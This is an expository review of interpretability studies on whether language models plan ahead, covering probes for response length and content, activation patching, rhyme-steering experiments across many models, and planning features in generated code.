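A probe can predict a response's content without detecting a long-range plan. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe could predict that the answer will contain "oui" or "non" instead of "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language of the first token. To block such shortcuts, Dong and colleagues had the models give an explanation before their answer. They also discarded responses that named the animal in the first two words.

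The scores for length and steps may, however, overstate how much the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains. To get more data, the team also cut responses off partway, recorded the hidden state at the cut, and recomputed the label, for example as the number of steps still to come. They kept each shortened response in the same split of the data as its original, which suggests that the test scores also cover points inside responses. It is much easier to tell that little text remains when a response is nearly finished than before it starts.

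### Base and chat models side by side

For length and steps, the most useful score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. It is 1 if the probe puts all the responses in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. To test transfer, the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other. For length, the scores were

| | Base, UltraChat | Chat, UltraChat | Base, moved to AlpacaEval | Chat, moved to AlpacaEval |
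|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

and for the number of reasoning steps they were

| | Base, GSM8K | Chat, GSM8K | Base, moved to MATH | Chat, moved to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
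| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that chat models do better on both length and number of steps, and that representations of both need reinforcement from post-training. Their results support this for length, where every chat model is far ahead of its base version. For steps, the chat models have a modest lead on GSM8K, but on MATH three base models score higher than their chat versions and the fourth ties. Most of what the probe reads about the number of steps therefore seems to come from pretraining.

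Even the gap in length prediction may not mean that base models look ahead less. A chat model has learned a consistent style of answering, so the length of its answer depends more regularly on the question. The prompts also differed. The chat models got only the request, while the base models got two worked examples first because they wouldn't reliably answer the request alone. Each probe predicted its own model's responses, and the base models' responses covered a narrower range of lengths, up to about 500 tokens instead of 800 to 1,000. A narrower range makes it harder to rank responses by length, even if the hidden states are equally informative.

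On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing for both base and chat models, and they also did so on the second dataset. (Guessing gets 25% of the animals right, 20% of the multiple-choice answers, and 50% on the last two tasks.) Dong and colleagues infer that models develop representations of content and behaviour during pretraining. The results are reasonable evidence that the information is already in base models. For the animals, however, the base models' prompt included four example stories, each with its animal named in brackets (an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel), which may have narrowed the choice.

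Dong and colleagues also compared how well probes predicted response length and story animals in ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Within each family, larger models gave better probe scores, but a large model from one family could score below a smaller one from another. All ten were chat models. The team left out base models because the examples didn't fit in the smaller ones' context windows, and the larger ones didn't follow the instructions when given the same prompts. The comparison therefore can't show whether pretraining alone produces more of this information as models grow.

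### How much the question gives away

A probe can also do well by detecting features of the question. Long math problems tend to need more steps than short ones, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. A probe that detects such features would easily beat random guessing, the baseline in Dong and colleagues' study, even if the model had not planned any of its response.

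Dong and colleagues argue that simple correlations of this kind don't explain the results, citing the layers where the information appears. Length and steps are easiest to read in the middle layers, and animals and multiple-choice answers in later ones. They take this gradual build-up as a sign of learned computation. But the probe reads the last position of the prompt, and information about earlier words has to reach that position through attention. Even a count of the words in the question would therefore become readable only after some layers.

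Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how far the wording alone can go in predicting length. They used chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained linear probes on the final token of the prompt, with no states from inside the response. On grade-school math problems, with Llama-3.1-8B, the average errors were

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
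| Always guessing the median length | 58.7 |
| Using only the length and words of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |

The wording thus accounts for half of the probe's improvement over the median. The other half must come from something that simple word statistics miss, such as how many operations the problem needs. The number of operations is still a fact about the problem, and a model could represent it without having decided how long to write.

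No predictor could have reduced the error to zero, because the software sampled tokens at random in this experiment. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt, a typical response differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. The hidden state can at best contain the typical length of the many possible responses, much as the best predictor in the accountant example spreads its probability over three jobs.

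Part of a response's length is determined during writing. The researchers compared two ways of predicting how many tokens remain. One takes the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written, while the other makes a new estimate from the hidden state at each token. The second was more accurate by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the later states contain information about length that the first estimate lacked.

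Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding the probe's direction to one layer. This changed the average response from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on the sign and strength. This shows that the direction can affect length, but they added it at every position, so it may only have made the model more or less likely to stop at each token. They also didn't compare it with a random direction. They deliberately avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate when it isn't being steered, and they leave base models to future work.

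### The dip in the middle and the models' own estimates

Dong and colleagues also tracked the story animal, and whether the model would answer a medical question correctly, through the response. They divided each response into equal segments and applied their trained probes at each division. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle, and rose again toward the end. They think the model begins with an overview of the response, then writes more locally, and has finally written enough to make the outcome clear.

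The probes may have caused some of this dip themselves. Their training data came from the ends of prompts and from responses cut off before the key information. If most of those cuts were close to the animal or the answer, the probes had little practice on the middle of a response, and the same information might have a different form there. And if the end of the prompt already represents a parrot, later positions can get it from there through attention, so a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. (*Internal Planning in Language Models* also trained separate probes for each distance ahead, and they gave no stable picture of long-range structure.)

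Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even though their prompts included examples with correct counts. The chat models did slightly better, but still much worse than the probes. The researchers see this as a gap between implicit planning and explicit self-awareness.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from many responses with known lengths, while a model asked to give a number gets at most a few examples. Nothing in ordinary text teaches the model to count its own future tokens. The probe may also do better simply because the hidden states contain clues to the length that the model itself doesn't use.

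### Swapping the state at the end of the prompt

Dong and colleagues count a successful probe as evidence of planning, but acknowledge that they didn't test whether the information it finds influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animal. They first repeated the probe on 1,000 children's stories, using only the last token of each prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one model both teams studied. This was close to the original result, so that result can't be due entirely to the states from inside responses. The probe scored near 0.6 on Qwen-3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models.

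They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that had led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. As the model processed the fox prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last token, in every layer, with those from the owl prompt. The model's first new token is then the one the owl prompt would have produced, and any later token that attends to that position gets the owl prompt's information. If that information determines the animal, the model should write about an owl.

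Every model tested switched to the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases. The animal changed at all in under 30% of cases. Some of the switches to the other prompt's animal may have been chance, because a disrupted model that picked at random from the other three common animals would choose that one a third of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the information is readable but that the models make little use of it. They also doubt that the task requires planning. In one response, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but almost any animal could be small and curious, so the model could wait until it reached the noun to choose one. A probe could still predict the animal earlier, because some openings make some animals more likely. If a story is set at a pond, for instance, a probe that detects the pond will often predict the frog.

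They caution that Llama-3-8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models in the experiment, responded to the swap more than the Qwen-3 models did. They add that several features may contribute to the choice of animal, and that changing it might require finding and replacing all of them. The swap covered every layer, so any features it missed would have to be at other positions. This is quite possible, since the fox story's opening sentence was still in the context and its hidden states were unchanged. A model that works out a suitable animal again at each token could recover the fox from there.

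So the experiment shows that the hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't usually determine the animal by itself. The model might still choose an animal early and represent it in several places. A stronger test would also replace the states for the rest of the instruction, which comes after the story's opening sentence. Still, Hanna and Ameisen's explanation seems more likely for this task, because nothing in the sentence before the noun depends on the animal, and training gives the model little reason to choose early. Ma and Rui found a similar gap with rhymes. Probes could predict the rhymes in three model families, but patching showed that only one model relied on that information.

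The same argument is weaker for the multiple-choice task. One chat model explained that a man who wants to be around people would go to a populated area, then chose "populated areas". An explanation like this has to lead to the answer, so a model could plan backward by working out the answer first and using it to choose the words of the explanation. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted these answers better than chance in both base and chat models, but Hanna and Ameisen ran the swap only for animals and only on chat models.

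## Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In the animal stories, a model could wait until it reached the noun to choose an animal without doing any worse. But in a couplet, the last word has to rhyme with the first line and also fit the words just before it, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until then may find that no word does both. Choosing a rhyme early can therefore help a model predict couplets well.

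In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model the company released in October 2024, chooses a rhyme before writing the line. They gave it "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking its most probable token each time, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

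The researchers expected the model to improvise. It would reach the last word with some features active for words that rhyme with "grab it" and others for things related to carrots and hunger, and it would choose "rabbit" because both kinds of feature supported it.

### Features for "rabbit" at the line break

To trace what the model did, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a type of transcoder in which each feature can affect all later layers. They then worked backward from "rabbit" to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to a particular output.

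The graph led to the line break after "grab it,". There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming with it, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features fed into others that made the model write the word. Neither candidate appears in the first line, so these features didn't just represent earlier text. The activation of both candidates also fits the idea that a good predictor represents several possible continuations at once.

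An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the idea by changing features in the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The suppression is weak evidence that the location matters, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. Adding "green" is stronger evidence, because that feature could be added at any token.

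The evidence so far shows forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers drew a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break supported features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a", which in turn supported "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that led to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also sampled 500 rewrites of the whole second line for each change, and found that the line's structure adapted to its new ending. By the strict definition, this couplet is a case of planning in both directions.

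The researchers then added either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the samples they list as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may stand for the animal more than for the exact word.

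None of these new lines rhyme with "light", but each leads naturally to its last word. The 70% therefore measures how often a word placed at the line break determines how the line ends, not how often the model puts a word there on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or that the model may not always plan.

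There are other reasons for caution. The team got a satisfying explanation from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as existence proofs from a biased sample. Nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model's weights or the transcoder. Since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a chat model, its planning could have come from post-training. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B completes the same couplet by improvising, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

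Anthropic has since repeated the analysis with a different tool on a larger chat model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. At the line break after "grab it,", the description included several mentions of a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed one hidden state from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break only.

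When steered strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer they didn't steer. Their descriptions can also contain false details, so the steering is better evidence than the descriptions. The experiment also reused the same couplet and tested another closed chat model.

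### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run on many models, so they used the averaged steering vectors described earlier instead of transcoders. The project cost $600 to $800 in computing, according to its page on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money. They tested 12 models with 1 to 32 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, 11 of them in both base and chat versions, for a total of 23.

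The researchers chose ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ake", and 20 pairs of sounds to steer between. To change the rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they ran the model on a first line that ended in "brick" and added the vector at either the last word or the line break. They then generated 1,000 second lines, 50 for each of 20 first lines not used for the averages.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the right one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming without steering.

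On its own, this is weak evidence of planning, because the vector may only change which sound the model looks up when it reaches the end of the second line. Steering at the last word worked best in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly encodes the word itself, so the steering may do little more than swap one word for another.

### Deleting the first line

The regeneration test addresses this objection. The researchers took a second line the model had written and removed its last word. They also removed the first line, so that nothing in the remaining text indicated a rhyme or even a poem. Then they had the model fill in the missing word and checked whether it rhymed with the removed first line.

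For the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model's usual second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it tended to write "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". A reader who sees only "And stood for years, enduring sun and" will probably guess "rain" without knowing the rhyme, because the earlier words suggest it. If the model had chosen the rhyme only at the last word, the earlier words would fit one rhyme sound no better than another, and a last word regenerated from them would have the right sound only by chance.

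Some regenerated words would have the rhyme's sound by chance, since some sounds are common in English. To estimate how often this would happen, Maar and colleagues measured how often the regenerated words had each of the other nine sounds and took the average. All 23 models scored above this average. In steered couplets, the regenerated words had the new sound about as often as those in ordinary couplets had the original one. Steering therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

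The test may also pick up a shared topic. If many first lines ending in "-ain" are about bad weather, their second lines will tend to be about weather too, and "rain" will come up often without planning. This could inflate the results for ordinary couplets. It's less of a problem for the steered ones, because their first line is about a brick house and anything that favours "rain" has to come from the steering vector. The vector is an average over many lines, and the researchers replaced sets in which too many lines ended in the same word. It may still contain some trace of a common theme, but I think planning better explains a result that holds in every model.

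The test can't show how early the plan takes effect. A model would pass even if it wrote "And stood for years, enduring" before choosing a rhyme, and only then turned towards "sun and rain". That would still be backward planning, but over two words instead of a whole line.

### Base models and chat models

The chat versions rhymed more reliably than the base versions, and larger models more reliably than smaller ones. The chat version of Gemma3 1B rhymed better than base Llama and Qwen models several times its size. It also slightly beat the chat version of Qwen3 8B, so the model family matters too. Steering also tended to change predictions in the middle of the line more in chat models. Maar and colleagues suggest that typical post-training may boost planning.

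Their scores may partly reflect whether a model tries to rhyme at all. A chat model treats "A rhyming couplet:" as a request and nearly always tries to rhyme, but a base model may continue with a second line that doesn't rhyme, which lowers its scores whether or not it could have planned a rhyme. All of the researchers' rhyming measures rose and fell together, along with how well a model rhymed. When the researchers kept only cases where the model rhymed reliably, the measures no longer moved together, and starting on the rhyme earlier didn't necessarily produce a better rhyme.

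Whether a base model rhymes can also depend heavily on the prompt. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that base Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt began with a complete rhyming couplet. A base model that scores poorly on a bare prompt may therefore be able to rhyme but lack any cue to do so.

The regeneration results are more informative here than the ranking. The 11 base models also did better than chance, so a model doesn't need chat training to choose words that lead towards a rhyme. It is still unclear whether chat training makes models better at this or just makes them try to rhyme more often.

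### The article before the answer

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test without poetry. They wrote questions that suggest one of two nouns, one taking "an" and the other "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". The prompt included two worked examples to show the model how to answer, with replies like "a bicycle". They computed a steering vector from 13 questions for each noun, then added it at or next to the question mark in new questions.

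Steering a question about elephants towards "whale" made the answer "whale" more common. It also made "an" less common and "a" more common, although the model writes the article before the noun. The articles shifted in the predicted direction in all 23 models. On neutral questions, which either noun could answer, the nouns shifted more in chat models than in base models. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, there was no clear difference between chat and base models.

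The article test has a weakness that the rhyme test doesn't. Questions about elephants and questions about whales call for different nouns, but also for different articles as the next word. A vector made from that difference could directly promote "a" as the next word, in addition to representing anything about whales. Steering with it could then change the article even if the model never used the noun to choose it. On the suggestive questions, steering produced the new noun much less often than a direct question about it did, so the vector didn't contain the whole answer.

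A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tried to separate the two. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". The model normally continued "are 3". When the researchers steered it towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they only added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the change in the number.

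This was the most favourable example. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the verb about 9% of the time and the number about as often. For questions whose answer was 1, it changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so it seems to have affected the verb directly. The keys example suggests that a planned number can influence the verb before it, but the other results show that an experiment can easily change the earlier word alone.

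### How the rhyme reaches the middle of the line

For the chat version of Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found out how the rhyme affects the words before it. A transformer runs attention several times in parallel at each layer. Each of these units is called an attention head and has its own way of deciding which earlier positions are relevant. (Attention heads are unrelated to the extra output heads in multi-token prediction.)

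The researchers steered the model at the line break and looked for a point in the second line where steering changed its preferred next word. In the brick couplet, that point came after "enduring". Without steering, "every" scored 2.6 higher than "sun", which made it about 13 times as probable after softmax. With steering, "sun" scored 5.48 higher than "every", which made it about 240 times as probable.

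They then removed the steering vector and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads with the outputs that those heads had under steering. This put "sun" ahead by 4.61. Moving from −2.6 to 4.61 is most of the way from −2.6 to 5.48, so the two heads had recovered

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets, they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Four hand-picked couplets in one model can't establish a general mechanism, and the researchers found that a different head mattered most in the question-answering task. But within these couplets, most of the rhyme's influence on the middle of the line passed through two small parts of the network.

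Throughout the second line, both heads attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In this respect, the model is much like the forgetful typist who rereads the page before each word. The heads strongly affect the output only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line, which suggests that the rhyme mainly influences the last phrase and has much less effect on the opening words.

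### Memory of a sound or choice of a word

Evidence of planning is hard to isolate at the last word of the first line. If the hidden state at "brick" contains the sound "-ick", that could reflect the word the model has just read, preparation for the coming rhyme, or both, and experiments at that position can't easily separate them. The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information there about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" features there even represented a word that wasn't in the text.

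Most open models don't seem to depend on the line break. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break instead of at the last word, the effect was pronounced only in the base and chat versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Its presence in the base versions suggests that pretraining had already produced it.

A feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model could use it to prepare a rhyme. It isn't active on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is finished. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break, and steering that model at the line break doesn't work well.

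Even Gemma3 27B seems to plan its rhymes using the last word as well as the line break. Blocking later tokens from attending to just one of these positions had little effect, and the model still rhymed and planned well. When the researchers blocked both, it could no longer do the task well. The regeneration score was highest when they blocked neither.

These results don't show whether the line break holds a particular word or just a sound, so the researchers steered there between "night" and "light", which rhyme. A representation of only the sound "-ight" wouldn't favour either word. The steering changed how often a line ended in the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between sounds had. The larger model may therefore represent something close to a specific word. But the first lines used to build the vector strongly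 suggested either "night" or "light", so the vector may have carried a general theme of darkness or brightness instead. The researchers suspect that planning for specific words develops in larger models, which would explain why it was easier to find in Claude.

### Rhymes that probes can read and models don't use

Ma and Rui studied the same question of location with probes and activation patching, in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. To test how far ahead probes can predict in ordinary text, they first had three models continue passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained linear probes to predict the tokens the models went on to write. Accuracy fell with each token further ahead. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a guess based only on how common each token was, whichever layer they were trained on.

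In the couplets, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes in the prose control predicted tokens at that distance. Hidden states don't usually contain readable information about a token eight places ahead, which suggests that such information depends on a constraint like rhyme. The control doesn't prove, however, that models never look that far ahead in prose.

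The probes also did much better at the last word and the line break than at the tokens of the second line. Ma and Rui measured this as the largest difference in accuracy, across layers, between the line break and the first token after it. In the Gemma-3 family, this difference rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. Ma and Rui couldn't distinguish it from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion weights, but it was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family.

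Patching gave a different result. The researchers used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". After one patch, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" became "and hoped that someone would appear". When they replaced the hidden states at every layer of a single position, the percentages of lines that switched to the other prompt's rhyme were

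| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The probes also found the rhyme there in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but replacing that information made almost no difference. Those models apparently continued to draw on the last word before the break.

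The researchers then patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62, and at layer 33 patching the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of the lines. That figure is uncertain because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A check with steering vectors on far more prompts showed the same reversal, with a success rate of 85% to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

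Ma and Rui traced the switch to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word before it. Patching any single head did nothing, but patching all five together changed 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter test, the researchers patched only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break. This changed 57% of the rhymes, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the entire hidden state. Patching randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

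These five heads move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break, whereas the two in Gemma2 9B move it from the end of the first line to the words of the second. One model could plausibly have both kinds, but nobody has traced the whole route in a single model.

I think this evidence alone is too weak to call the information Gemma-3-27B holds at the line break a plan. The heads may only copy the sound of "fright" from one token to the next, without the model having chosen "night". The test also counted only final rhymes. In the prompts that the researchers list, the second line already has its first few words, such as "and hoped that", so a new rhyme could not have changed how the line began. The regeneration test provides evidence that Gemma-3-27B writes a line to lead up to its rhyme.

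Ma and Rui give the family and size of their models but don't say whether they used base or chat versions. Their Qwen3-32B was presumably a chat model, since Maar and colleagues could find no public base version. Ma and Rui's results therefore can't show whether the switch in Gemma-3-27B comes from pretraining. But the steering results for the base version of Gemma-3-27B make it unlikely that chat training created the whole effect.

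### Small base models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result on four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The models read a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, added a feature for another word, and repeated this at every token. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, only one position had an effect in each setup. It was nearly always the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, whereas in Haiku it was the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature at the final token raised the probability of the new word from about 1 in 20 million to 48%.

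An effect at that position is not evidence of planning. A feature that promotes a word works best when the model is about to write one, and randomly chosen features also had their largest effects there. Jacopin originally presented the same pattern as a replication of Anthropic's finding, but corrected the claim in July 2026.

Jacopin then let the models write the whole last line and steered at the line break before it. In one set of 720 lines, the added word appeared at the start of the line 703 times, and the rhyme six words later didn't change. This may be due to how the features were chosen. Jacopin picked features by the words they promote as output, while Anthropic's researchers found theirs by working backward from a finished line. Features picked by output may make a model write a word immediately, even if the model represents planned words in some other way.

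The last experiment avoided this problem by using no features. Jacopin replaced every layer's hidden state at the line break with the one from a matching poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. So the line break has almost no influence on the rhyme in these base models. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends and does not claim to refute it.

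Base models may still be able to plan a rhyme. The line break had little or no effect in Ma and Rui's small models either, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 chat models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Model size and family, rather than chat training, could therefore explain the result. Jacopin also replaced only the line break, leaving the word before it in the context, and Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at that word in every base model they tried.

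## Planned tokens in code, in base and chat versions of one model

Programming is a better task than rhyming for comparing base and chat models. A base model may write a bad couplet even if it is able to rhyme. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and an early token in code often limits what can come later. In Python, for example, a comma after a function's first argument usually means that another argument is coming.

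In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They concluded that chat training refines planning that the base model already does. If that is right, pretraining is enough to produce some planning.

### Two criteria for a planned token

The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders, 16,384 for each of the model's 26 layers. A feature counts as a planning feature if it meets two criteria.

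The first criterion is future-token encoding. Each feature makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A feature meets the criterion if the top ten tokens in its ranking include one that the model writes later.

The second is precursor influence. The researchers suppress the feature at an early position by computing

new hidden state = old hidden state − α × direction of the feature

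where α sets the strength, and let the model write the rest again. Three things must happen. The next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears from the output.

This is close to Hanna and Ameisen's combination of forward and backward planning, but taken literally it excludes their example "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun.

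If a feature points to a later token but affects the output only just before that token, the researchers call it improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the later token is already in the prompt, since the feature could simply reflect text the model has read. They also use "can't say" if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, since this could mean that suppression removed a plan or just damaged the model. They label features that point to no later token "neither".

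### Narrowing the search

With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations to test. The researchers narrowed them down in five steps:

1. They chose one token in the model's output and estimated how much each feature contributed to it. They kept the smallest set of features that could recover at least 60% of the prediction with all the others set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
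2. From these, they kept the features that pointed to a later token, and merged those pointing to the same token into groups of about 50.
3. They suppressed each whole group at several strengths and checked for precursor influence.
4. For the groups that passed, they worked backwards through the text to find the earliest position where suppression still removed the later token.
5. They tested the remaining features just before the later token. Those that had an effect only there counted as improvisation.

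The search starts from the features that contribute to the next token, so it can only find plans that already affect that token. It would miss a rhyme that the model had planned but wasn't yet using.

### The carrot couplet

The researchers first tried the search on the carrot couplet, for which Lindsey and colleagues had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran the search at each token before "habit" in that line, and no feature met both criteria.

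They then examined the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit" by hand. One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to words of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Anthropic's researchers had wrongly expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding of rhyme planning in models with as few as one billion weights, because the two methods test for different things. Nainani and colleagues' first criterion requires a feature that points to the exact word, and most small models seem to represent the sound of a rhyme instead. A model that prepared to end the line on any word with the right sound could therefore fail the test. The Gemma-2-2B result also comes from a single couplet. It's good evidence that the model didn't choose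 "habit" in advance, but weaker evidence that it didn't prepare to rhyme at all.

### The tetrahedral-number function

One of the programming tasks is to write a Python function that computes the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The chat model writes a short description, handles the cases where n is 1 or less, and then writes "return". Next, it opens a bracket and writes the standard formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`.

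When the model predicts that opening bracket, features that promote "2" are already active, although the "2" isn't in the prompt and comes about a dozen tokens later. When the researchers suppressed these features with α at 80, the next token was "tet" instead of the bracket, and the model went on to define the function recursively, as `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, without the "2". Nainani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model opens the bracket because it is already planning the factor (n + 2).

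(Their appendix gives the suppressed token as "1", but this is probably a slip. The new output still contains a 1, and so does the text before it, so a plan for "1" would not have met their criteria.)

On the same task, the base model had features for "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right one. The four outputs were

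| Model | Expression after "return" | Result for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6 | 35 (correct) |
| Chat, "2" suppressed | previous tetrahedral number + 1 | 5 |
| Base | 1 + 2(n − 1) | 9 |
| Base, "−" suppressed | n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6 | 35 (correct) |

Nainani and colleagues describe these as competing plans. One would expect them from next-token training, which rewards a model for keeping several likely continuations available. On this view, chat training made the right option prevail over the others, rather than teaching the model the formula or how to aim for it.

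I find the last row of the table the most convincing result in the paper. Strong suppression can easily damage a model, and a damaged model will often write a wrong program but is unlikely to write a correct one by accident. The base model must already have had the right formula available. It's less clear whether the model was planning. Both formulas contain a "2", so the features for "2" didn't commit the model to either of them. The model may also have been choosing between two likely ways to start the expression, with the suppression just changing which one it picked.

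The search also wrongly traced the plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At "find", the prompt hasn't mentioned tetrahedral numbers yet, so a feature there can't be part of a plan to write (n + 2). More likely, it responds to something else and happens to have "2" among its top ten tokens. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that for some features that meet both criteria, only one of the ten tokens is related to the task. The "2" features at later positions could still be real plans, but meeting both criteria isn't enough to show that they are.

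### When one changed token changes the whole program

Another task is to write a function that sorts a list of pairs, each a school subject and a mark, by mark. The chat model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the "1" selects the second item in each pair, the mark. The researchers suppressed features for "1" while the model was predicting the comma after "marks". The model closed the bracket instead, giving `sorted(marks)`, which sorts by subject and fails the tests.

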